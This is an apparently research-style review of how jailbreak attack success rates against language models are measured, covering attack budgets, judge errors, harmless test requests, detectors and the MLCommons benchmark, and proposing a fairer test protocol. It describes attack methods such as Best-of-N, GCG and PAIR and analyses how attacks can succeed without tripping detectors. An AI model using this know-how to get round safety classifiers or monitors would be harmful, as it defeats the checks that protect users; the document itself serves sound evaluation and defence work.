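Two of He and colleagues' tests allow a cleaner comparison because they share two target models and the same set of requests, JailbreakBench. With 100 calls and Llama Guard 4 as judge, Best-of-N succeeded on 79% of requests with GPT-OSS 20B and 74% with GPT-OSS 120B. With 20 calls and GPT-4o as judge, it succeeded on 33% and 36%, an average drop of 42 points. Across all five targets in the first test, Best-of-N succeeded on 38% of requests after 10 calls, 60% after 30 and 79% after 100, so a cut to 20 calls should lower the rate by 19 to 40 points. If the GPT-OSS models follow that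 five-model average, the change of judge would explain the remaining 2 to 23 points.

Differences in code may also affect success rates. Fang and colleagues re-implemented 30 published attacks and matched each paper's requests, target model, settings and, where feasible, judge. Their success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, ranging from 16 points below to 20 above. This agreement is slightly overstated, because they reworked attacks that scored more than ten points below the published rate but not those that scored above it. Still, no gap came near the 63 points between the two Best-of-N averages, which suggests that test conditions matter more here than differences in code.

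The published figures don't show how much each cause contributed to the 63-point difference, because no test changed one condition at a time between the two set-ups. Security Cube's two figures for Best-of-N on Mistral also disagree, as noted earlier.

### What a success rate estimates

An ASR measures how often an attack succeeded on the requests in one test. People usually cite it to support a broader claim, such as that one attack is stronger than another or that a new model is safer than the last. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft Research examine when ASRs support such claims. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the survival rate among all similar patients.

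A comparison of two ASRs is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A trial that compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second is measurement validity, which requires each ASR to accurately measure the probability it stands for.

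To define that probability, a tester has to specify what counts as a harmful answer, what kinds of request the attacker might make, and what access and resources the attacker has. The tester must also specify how the results of several attempts combine into one verdict on a request. Papers often describe this last step vaguely, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that the published code often omits the calculation too. Confidence intervals don't solve this problem, because they show how much a result might vary with another sample of requests but can't correct for measuring the wrong quantity.

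### 392 chances against one

Their main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which introduced generation exploitation. The attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its next token. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for this attack and 31% for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

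Generation exploitation had more chances to succeed than GCG. It collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking answer, and the judge assessed that one. GCG searched for 500 steps and then got a single answer to its final prompt. Generation exploitation's 89% is therefore close to the probability that at least one of 392 answers is harmful, while GCG's 31% is the probability that a single answer is.

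If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98%. A chance of about 0.6% would be enough to reach 89%, if it were the same for every request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would take 392 of the 500 prompts GCG produces during its search and count a success if any of them works.

They also repeated the experiment to test whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under most settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. When each request got 49 answers, the rate rose steadily with temperature. Generation exploitation may even be weaker than GCG when each request gets one answer, although the 20% and the 31% come from separate experiments.

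A higher temperature can raise the success rate over 49 answers without changing the rate for one answer, because it spreads the chance of success over more requests. In an invented example with two requests, one has a 40% chance of success per answer and the other has none, so the one-answer rate is 20%. After 49 answers to each, the first request has almost certainly produced a harmful answer and the second never will, so the rate is 50%. If a higher temperature changes the chances to 30% and 10%, the one-answer rate is still 20%, but the rate after 49 answers is over 99%.

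Papers can also combine results across prompt templates in different ways. Suppose an attacker has ten templates, each of which works on a different tenth of the requests. The best single template has a success rate of 10%, but the rate is 100% if a request counts as a success when any template works on it. Papers have used the label "Top-1" for both calculations. The single-template rate can also be too optimistic if the tester picks the best template using the same requests that appear in the final score, because some of that template's lead will be luck.

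### Plain requests as a baseline

Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks but did not repeat the plain requests as a baseline. An attack could succeed on any of about 50 attempts, while each plain request got one answer. Plain requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. By this measure, repetition alone did better than most of the attacks in the original study. The best of those attacks, LLM-Adaptive, had reached 88% on this model, but most of the others were below 60%.

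The 83% may be misleading for several reasons. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge and acknowledge that this rules out a direct comparison. Very high temperatures can produce rambling text, which a judge may misclassify. Many of the 160 requests are also close to harmless, so a model might reasonably answer them. Plain repetition is not always so competitive either. On HarmBench requests to newer models, Best-of-N clearly outperformed it with the same number of calls. The 83% result mainly weakens claims about attacks that nobody has compared with plain repetition.

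### When the judge is wrong

Even when two tests count attempts in the same way, their judges can distort the results. Suppose each request gets one answer, and let

- α be the true share of requests that get a harmful answer,
- TPR, the judge's true positive rate, be the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful, and
- FPR, the judge's false positive rate, be the share of other answers that it wrongly marks as harmful.

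The judge correctly counts a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures, so

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two target models, and the same arithmetic applies to two attacks. Each attack gets harmful answers to 50 of 100 requests, and the judge classifies 80 of the 100 answers correctly for both.

| Attack | TPR | FPR | Real successes counted | Failures counted | Measured ASR |
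|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 38 | 8 | 46% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 45 | 15 | 60% |

B appears 14 points stronger although the attacks are equal. A paper that reported only the judge's overall accuracy would give readers no hint of the problem, because the accuracy is 80% for both. If the tester knows both error rates for each attack, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

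For A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 50%, and B gives the same result.

False positives inflate measured success rates most when real successes are rare, as they are on well-defended models. If an attack truly succeeds on 2% of requests and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the measured attack success rate is 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the apparent successes are false positives.

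Changing the judge can also change which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results for LLM-Adaptive in which a rule-based judge found that the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

### Why judge errors depend on the attack

Researchers usually validate a judge on ordinary answers, but attacks can produce answers that look quite different. An unreadable suffix like those GCG creates may cause the target to produce nonsense that sounds harmful. Huang and colleagues had to filter out answers that contained only the target's symbol for an unknown word or for the end of a text, because their judge marked them as harmful. With semantic attacks, a judge may miss harmful content in a fictional frame or count an unpleasant but useless answer as a success.

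Other errors come from the way an attack selects its answers. Best-of-N keeps trying until the judge reports a success, so it will sometimes stop at an answer that the judge wrongly counted as one. One variant of GCG includes the judge's verdict in its search and may produce harmless answers that the judge counts as harmful. PAIR also uses a judge's scores to revise its prompts, but its measured success rate is less affected by that judge's errors if the final verdict comes from a different judge that makes different mistakes.

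*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests these ideas with human labels. The study ran plain requests, GCG, its judge-guided variant, Best-of-N and PAIR on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests. People then labelled 6,642 answers that an automated StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful, and found only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong counts.) The labellers counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work.

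Four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, then assessed a balanced subset of the labelled answers. On average they were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the target model and the subject of the request. The study found that Best-of-N benefited disproportionately from false positives, so some of its 81% average in Fair-ASR may be judge error, though the study did not test Llama Guard 4.

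The coin-flip result applies to difficult cases. One judge had already classified every answer in the sample as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. The study corrects for false positives by multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of its reported successes that are real, so an ASR of 80% with a precision of 25% becomes 20%. This correction can't restore any successes the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the answers it had rejected.

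Xu and colleagues' results look much more reassuring. On 300 human-labelled answers from JailbreakBench, the ASR calculated from Llama Guard's judgments was within 8.3 points of the human figure, and the ASR from a judge made of several cooperating models was within 0.3 points. However, this measure lets opposite mistakes cancel out. A judge that wrongly accepts ten failures and wrongly rejects ten successes gets the right ASR, but its errors may not balance on the next attack.

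A target model's style can also affect the judge. Two quite different judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe answers for harmful ones because of their style, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The judge may also change over time. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that many researchers use commercial models as judges and that companies update these models. Two papers that name the same judge may therefore have used different versions of it.

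### Test requests that are not harmful

A success rate also depends on whether the test requests deserve a refusal. Chu and colleagues wrote their requests to violate the usage policies of major providers, but one is for tips on using adult dating apps and another is for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, be borderline for seven, and be clearly allowed for two.

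Many of the borderline requests ask whether the model can do something, such as write campaign material for different groups of voters, but don't name a campaign or a group. Llama 3 answered one by saying it could help and asking for details. Another of its answers was a phone script so generic that it would hardly persuade anyone. High success rates in this category are therefore poor evidence that a model will help run a prohibited campaign.

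Requests like these also make attacks look more alike. If a model answers a share h of the requests without any attack, and an attack succeeds on a share q of the rest, then

ASR = h + (1 − h) × q

With h at 40%, an attack that succeeds on half of the genuinely harmful requests scores 70%, and one that succeeds on a quarter of them scores 55%. The first attack is twice as effective on those requests, but its score is only 15 percentage points higher. Comparisons between subjects are even less reliable, because nobody has checked whether, for example, the requests about hate speech are as difficult as those about adult content.

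Developers may also train their models to refuse different things. Schwinn and colleagues note that some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure of robustness, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. An average success rate over all subjects therefore depends on both a model's resistance to attack and its developer's policy.

Public test requests can become less useful if developers train on them. Xu and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning two older models on HarmBench. Best-of-N's success rate on Mistral then fell from 46% to 4%. Across all attacks, success fell by about 28 points on HarmBench and 26 points on a new set with little overlap, so the models had not simply memorised the requests. A low score on a familiar benchmark may therefore reflect a real improvement, but it is hard to know how much without testing new requests.

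### The same problems with detection rates

Detection rates also depend on what is counted. The detector in the earlier example flags 5% of single prompts but has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 80. For the same attack and detector, one paper could correctly report a detection rate of 5% and another 98%.

Harmless test requests distort detection rates too. If only a share h of the supposed attack prompts are harmful, the measured detection rate is

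h × D + (1 − h) × F

where D is the detection rate on the harmful prompts and F is the false positive rate on the others. With h at 60%, D at 95% and F at 5%, an excellent detector appears to catch only 59% of attacks.

Another difficulty arises when the judge and the detector are the same model. In Fair-ASR, an answer counts as harmful only if Llama Guard 4 classifies it as harmful. If a tester added Llama Guard 4 as an output filter with the same instructions and threshold, it would block every answer that counted as a success, so the undetected success rate would be zero for any attack. Harmful answers that Llama Guard 4 missed would pass the filter, but they would not count as successes.

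Security Cube has a milder version of this problem, because Llama Guard is both one of its defences and part of its judging procedure. The GPT-4o judge and the human reviewers reduce the risk but can't remove it, since the reviewers looked only at answers on which the two automated judges disagreed.

### Finding a single failure

Testing of this kind, often called red teaming, doesn't always need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that it can also serve as an "existence proof", which shows that a system can fail in a certain way or reveals a weakness nobody had thought to look for. For example, experts found universal jailbreaks for one version of Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic could study and fix the weakness without knowing what share of all possible attacks would have worked.

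For the most dangerous requests, an attacker may need only one complete and correct answer, so an average success rate can be irrelevant. Someone still has to confirm that the answer is harmful, and an expert can examine one answer far more carefully than is possible for the thousands in a benchmark.

A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret, because an attack that rarely works can fail hundreds of times in a row.

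## How a fair comparison would be designed

A fair comparison of two attacks changes one factor at a time. A jailbreak test's result depends on the attacker's access, the attack's settings, the target system, the detectors, the budget and the judge, so a tester has to fix all of these before sending the first prompt.

### Separating access, search and wording

A protocol first specifies whether the attacker sees only the target's answers or also its token probabilities or weights, and whether the attacker controls one account or hundreds. It also specifies what the attacker knows about the detectors, including whether the attacker can download them.

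The tester then varies access, search and wording separately. A test could combine three wordings (persuasion, a fictional scene and a programming task) with three searches (a single prompt, independent samples, and revision after each answer). If revision beats independent sampling with all three wordings, the advantage comes from the search. Comparing PAIR with Best-of-N doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because PAIR writes readable scenarios and Best-of-N distorts the text. To measure what gradients add, the tester would run the same search over tokens with and without them. Testing nine combinations on 200 requests, with up to 20 calls per request, takes at most 36,000 calls, or 180,000 for five complete runs.

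Each attack also has its own settings, and the result from one version can misrepresent the others. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR in nine versions on Mistral 7B. The best version succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, but the average across all nine was 39.7%. They recommend reporting both figures and the union, the share of requests that at least one version breaks. The union was 88% for PAIR's three sets of instructions, each run for three rounds.

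Three versions make up to three times as many attempts as one, and the extra attempts alone could explain the high union. At the paper's measured success rates, three independent attempts would break about 93% of requests. The paper instead takes the high union as evidence that different versions break different requests. Running the best version three times would show whether the gain comes from the different versions or the extra attempts.

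Many attacks also use a helper model to write their prompts. Hong and colleagues ran one such attack against Qwen3 8B with four different helpers, and the success rate ranged from 27% to 61%. Two of the helpers sometimes refused to write the prompts. A fair test gives every attack the same helper, or the same choice of helpers, and chooses settings using practice requests that are not counted in the final score.

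### The requests and the complete target system

The tester should run every attack on the same requests, each of which should clearly deserve a refusal under the developer's own policy. The tester should also send the requests undisguised, with the same budget as the attacks, because repeated sampling alone can produce harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to 50 plain requests when they sampled one answer per request. When they sent each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature, their StrongREJECT-style judge flagged at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and a rough check by hand put the share at 42%. An attack that needs 100 calls to reach 45% on this model may therefore be no more effective than repeating the plain request.

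Comparing each request with and without the attack is more informative than comparing two averages, because an attack can also turn a harmful answer into a harmless one. Hong and colleagues tested 16 attacks on six hosted models and five open models that they ran themselves. On the hosted models, the attacks turned 20.4% of answers from safe to harmful and 4.2% from harmful to safe. On the open models, 21.2% became harmful and 20.3% became safe. One open model, Ministral 8B, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain requests but to 24.8% on average under attack. In some cases the model could not follow the rewritten request, so its lower attack success rate does not show that it was safer.

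A fair comparison would also specify the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that a service gives its model. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attack prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt, using ordinary personality descriptions unrelated to safety. LLM-Adaptive's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%, while AutoDAN's rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities raised the success rate, although none made the model answer plain harmful requests.

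A fair comparison has to fix and report the model version, system prompt, temperature and every filter around the model. Ideally, it would repeat the test with several system prompts that real services use.

### Setting the detectors

For each detector, the tester chooses a threshold that gives a stated false positive rate on harmless prompts, then keeps it fixed. The prompts should include unusual ones, such as source code, crime fiction, toxicology questions, pasted tables and text in less common languages. The tester should report the false positive rate for each group separately, because an average can hide a serious failure, such as the bigram filter's rejection of most requests in Finnish.

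Measuring a low false positive rate requires many harmless prompts. If a detector flags none of 3,000 harmless prompts, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. A test with 200 harmless prompts can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. The rate must also use the same unit as the attack, so it should be measured per conversation for an attack that unfolds over a conversation, and per account for a monitor of whole accounts.

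A fair comparison would describe how each detector works, because a name doesn't identify it well enough. Hong and colleagues tested what they called a perplexity filter, and it lowered attack success by only 2.7 percentage points. But it scored the target's answers, while perplexity filters usually score prompts, so this result is weak evidence of how well the usual filters detect GCG.

### Budgets, judges and repeated runs

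All attacks need the same query budget, and every answer from the target should count towards it, as He and colleagues required in Fair-ASR. Prompts that an input guard blocks before they reach the target should count too, because the attacker has used an attempt and the provider has received evidence of the attack.

Changing the budget can reverse a ranking. In tests on Vicuna by Nguyen and colleagues, the rephrasing attack led DeepInception by 32 points under the original settings. It trailed by 50 points when each attack could collect at most five answers per request, though its parallel searches had also been cut from five to one. Attacks that make the same number of calls can still use different amounts of computation, so a full report would list calls to helper models and computation separately.

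Another option is to express the budget in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions. The full paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search. If the search found none for a model, the paper gives a statistical lower bound instead of an infinite cost. The reasoning is similar to the calculation for harmless prompts. If 1,000 independent candidates all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker should expect to try more than 300 candidates to find one that works.

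The tester should check the judge separately for each attack. People should label a sample of answers from every attack, including answers that the judge rejected, without knowing which attack produced them. The tester can then correct each ASR with the judge-error formula given earlier. A judge's verdict can also depend on the text it is given alongside the answer. Hong and colleagues had one classifier judge the same saved answers from a single attack twice. It marked 83% to 94% of them as harmful when given the attack prompt as the description of the harmful behaviour, but only 3% to 18% when given the original request, a drop of 71 to 87 points depending on the helper model. Another judge, which was given only the answers, marked 27% to 61% as harmful. Human labels are needed to tell which of these figures is most accurate.

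Running each attack several times shows how much of its success rate is due to chance. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that an attack's success rate can fall by up to 30 percentage points if a prompt has to work on more than one attempt. The choice of requests adds further uncertainty. Suppose one attack succeeds on 108 of 200 requests and another on 96, and their results differ on 60 of the requests. The first leads by 6 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 7.5 points. If the pattern of results stayed the same, distinguishing the two attacks would take more than 300 requests.

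### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A comparison should include published attacks in their original form and versions adapted to evade the detectors being tested. Separate teams should adapt the attacks, with equal time, computing power and access to the detectors. The teams would use practice requests, and the tester would run the finished attacks on requests the teams had not seen.

If the detector is private, the tester should also count the calls an attacker makes while adapting, because the provider may close the account before the attack is ready.

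The comparison should also let defenders adapt. In one simple design, the attackers adapt, the defenders retrain their detectors at the same false positive rate, and the attackers try again. The tester reports the result of each round. The detectors, prompts and answers should stay in a closed environment throughout, because a successful adaptive attack also shows others how to evade a detector.

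### Undetected success at different budgets

The undetected success rate combines these measurements. It counts a request as a success only if the attack obtains a harmful answer with no flag on that exchange or any earlier one.

A simple model shows how the rate depends on the budget. Let p be the probability that a call gets a harmful answer and d the probability that a detector flags the call. Suppose that the two are independent, that neither changes from call to call, and that the first flag ends the attack. Each call then has three possible results:

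- an undetected success, with probability p(1 − d), after which the attacker stops;
- a flag, with probability d, which ends the attack;
- an unflagged failure, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), after which the attacker tries again.

To succeed on the third call, for example, the attacker needs two unflagged failures followed by an undetected success. Adding up these probabilities for every call from the first to the last, B, gives a geometric series whose sum is

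p(1 − d) / [d + p(1 − d)] × [1 − ((1 − p)(1 − d))^B]

The fraction on the left is the highest undetected success rate the attack can ever reach, and the factor on the right is the share of that maximum reached within B calls. In the following invented example, attack A has p = 0.40 and d = 0.30, and attack B has p = 0.05 and d = 0.02. The ASR columns give the success rate with no detector.

| Calls | A, ASR | A, undetected success | B, ASR | B, undetected success |
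|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 28% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 92% | 48% | 23% | 21% |
| 10 | 99% | 48% | 40% | 36% |
| 20 | 100% | 48% | 64% | 54% |
| 100 | 100% | 48% | 99% | 71% |

Attack A has the higher ASR at every budget, and attack B has the lower detection rate per call, but neither measure is enough to determine which is more dangerous. A is far more likely to succeed undetected with a few calls, but it soon either succeeds or gets caught, and B overtakes it at the sixteenth call. With a large budget, the comparison depends on the ratio of undetected successes to flags, which is 14 to 15 for A and 49 to 20 for B. A report should plot undetected success over a range of budgets, next to the ASR and detection rate, because a single figure at one budget would hide the change in ranking.

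The comparison also depends on how the provider responds to a flag. If the provider blocks only the flagged exchange and lets the user continue, A gets an unblocked harmful answer within 20 calls 99.9% of the time, compared with 63% for B. The attacker keeps any harmful answers obtained after a flag, even though they don't count as undetected successes.

### Why real calls are not independent

Whether a call is flagged often depends on whether it succeeded, since an output guard has more to detect in a harmful answer than in a refusal. Suppose the detector flags 21% of attack B's harmful answers and 1% of its failed calls. It still flags 2% of calls overall, but B's undetected success rate after 20 calls falls from 54% to 47%.

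Flags on different calls are also correlated, because near-duplicate prompts tend to pass or fail a detector together. In the extreme case, a detector flags either every prompt in a series or none. A's undetected success rate after 20 calls would then be 70% and B's 63%, so A would again rank higher. An account monitor has a different effect, because each suspicious message makes the next one more likely to trigger an alarm.

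The probability of success varies between requests and, for iterative attacks, from one call to the next. A tester therefore can't calculate how often an attack succeeds undetected from its published attack success and detection rates. The tester has to run complete attacks with the detectors in place and record, for each request, which call first got a harmful answer and which first triggered a flag.

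If the detectors record flags without blocking anything, a single run can provide the ASR, detection rate and undetected success rate for every budget up to the maximum. An attack that reacts to being blocked needs a second run with blocking turned on.

### How far existing tests go

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and research institutions that publishes AI benchmarks, released a new jailbreak test in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in unusual detail. The table compares it with four other tests that each meet part of the protocol.

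| Test | Calls per request | Added detectors | Effect on harmless inputs | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Up to 100 for every attack | None | – | – |
| Boreiko and colleagues | Varies by attack | One perplexity filter | About 0.1% flagged | Yes |
| Fang and colleagues | Varies by attack | None | – | – |
| Hong and colleagues | Varies by attack | Nine defences | Measured but not equalised | Partly |
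| MLCommons | One for each attack prompt | None | – | – |

None of the five reports an undetected success rate.

*Jailbreak Foundry* addresses a more basic requirement, that a test should run the attack its inventors described. Fang and colleagues used AI agents to rebuild their 30 attacks, 22 with the original code and eight from the paper alone, in an average of 28 minutes each. The rebuilt attacks scored an average of 0.26 percentage points above the published results. This average understates the typical gap of 5.7 points given earlier, because scores that were too high cancelled out scores that were too low. The largest overshoot came partly from more reliable retries, so the rebuilt attack may have had more chances than the original.

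Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks both from the paper alone and with the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with a published average of 77.0%. One attack gained 48.6 points from the code. The average with the code is so high partly because they chose some of the five attacks for having exceeded their published results when rebuilt.

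They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. GPT-OSS 120B had an average ASR of only 9%, and half the attacks never succeeded on it, but one succeeded 82% of the time. A model's average therefore depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes. Each attack ran with its own settings, so the budgets were not equal.

Hong and colleagues come closest to varying one thing at a time. They tested 11 models, 20 attacks and nine defences on the same 100 requests and scored every answer with three judges. On the hosted models, attacks that encode or transform a request led the other attacks by 2.3 percentage points, but they trailed by 1.7 points when the researchers excluded one attack, CodeChameleon. Attacks that use a language model to search had a similar advantage, which also disappeared when the researchers excluded one attack.

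Their defence results show why a comparison needs a fixed false positive rate. A crude filter based on a list of phrases cut the average ASR on the hosted models from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also cut accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 points. On the open models, a defence that assesses the user's intent cut the ASR from 37.9% to 6.9% and reduced accuracy by 4 points, with larger losses on open-ended tasks. Another defence raised the ASR by 3.2 points according to one judge and lowered it by 2.0 points according to another.

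The margins of error come from repeatedly resampling the 100 requests, using the same sample for every attack and defence in a comparison. They cover uncertainty about the requests but not variation between runs. Iterative attacks could respond to the defended system, but no attack was designed against a particular defence. The test also excludes multi-turn conversations, and no one has checked its judges against human labels.

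### The MLCommons benchmark

The MLCommons benchmark compares plain and disguised versions of the same requests. It tests eight open-weight systems on 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. MLCommons ran 12 single-message attacks from existing work but analysed only 11, because its judge could not handle the answers to the other. Across all systems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. MLCommons calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

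Most of that average gap came from the three smaller systems, which averaged about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. MLCommons suggests that these models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or that the judge may have missed harmful content in unusual formats. The results do not show which explanation is right.

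The effect also varied by subject and attack. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass harm, though the violent crime baseline reflects only three unsafe answers out of 192. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The other attack categories ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain requests.

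The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. On a calibration set of 859 answers labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because systems that never gave an unsafe answer would then be rated unsafe 37.9% of the time, twice the rate that MLCommons measured under attack. The calibration answers were presumably harder to judge than the plain refusals in a full run, so the size of the error in the main results is unknown. Most of the human labels also came from one person, although nine people labelled a first set of 40 answers and agreed closely on the final verdict (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

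The judge scores whether an answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. For most categories, the top score on either measure is enough to make an answer unsafe, so an answer that fully endorses a crime counts as unsafe even if it doesn't explain how to commit it.

MLCommons also reports that Qwen2.5 7B, one of the smaller systems tested in its benchmark, had helped generate the prompts for one attack and choose the settings for all of them, which may have made it look more vulnerable. The benchmark excludes white-box and multi-turn attacks, adds no detectors and sends fixed prompts, so it can show how much known single-message attacks weaken a model's refusals, but it can't compare the four categories of attack or measure how easily attacks are detected.

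### What to publish

MLCommons withholds the prompts, code and names of its attacks, the judge's component models and settings, and each system's results by category of harm and attack. The prompts could help attackers, and developers could train their models to refuse those prompts without making the models safer in general. Because nobody can recall a published result, MLCommons based each decision about what to publish on the worst realistic harm. It keeps the full records for authorised auditors and researchers, but the only outside review of the attack code it mentions so far is by one of its own member organisations.

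Withholding results can also do harm. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that publishing each system's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons plans to publish them once it can give reliable margins of error.

Others publish much more. Fang and colleagues have released their code, while acknowledging that this makes known attacks easier to misuse. Hong and colleagues have released 445,752 jailbreak prompts collected from 48 existing sources, along with the 166,200 answers from their main test and the judges' verdicts. Other researchers can use the saved answers to try a different judge without rerunning the attacks. The five attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt twice show how much a replication can lose without the original code.

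Testers could withhold the prompts and answers and still preserve most of the scientific value for comparing success and stealth. They could publish a row for each request and run, giving the type of attack, the number of calls, when the first harmful answer and first flag occurred, and the judge's verdict. Anyone could then redraw the curves, recalculate the margins of error and check whether one subject or attack dominates the result. Independent auditors would still need the prompts and answers to check the judge, and at least some of these auditors should come from outside the organisation that ran the test.

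Adaptive attacks call for more caution than old templates because they may work against detectors in current use. Testers should tell the provider before publishing such attacks and allow time for a fix. Advance notice doesn't help with open-weight models and downloadable detectors, because the provider can't update copies people already have.
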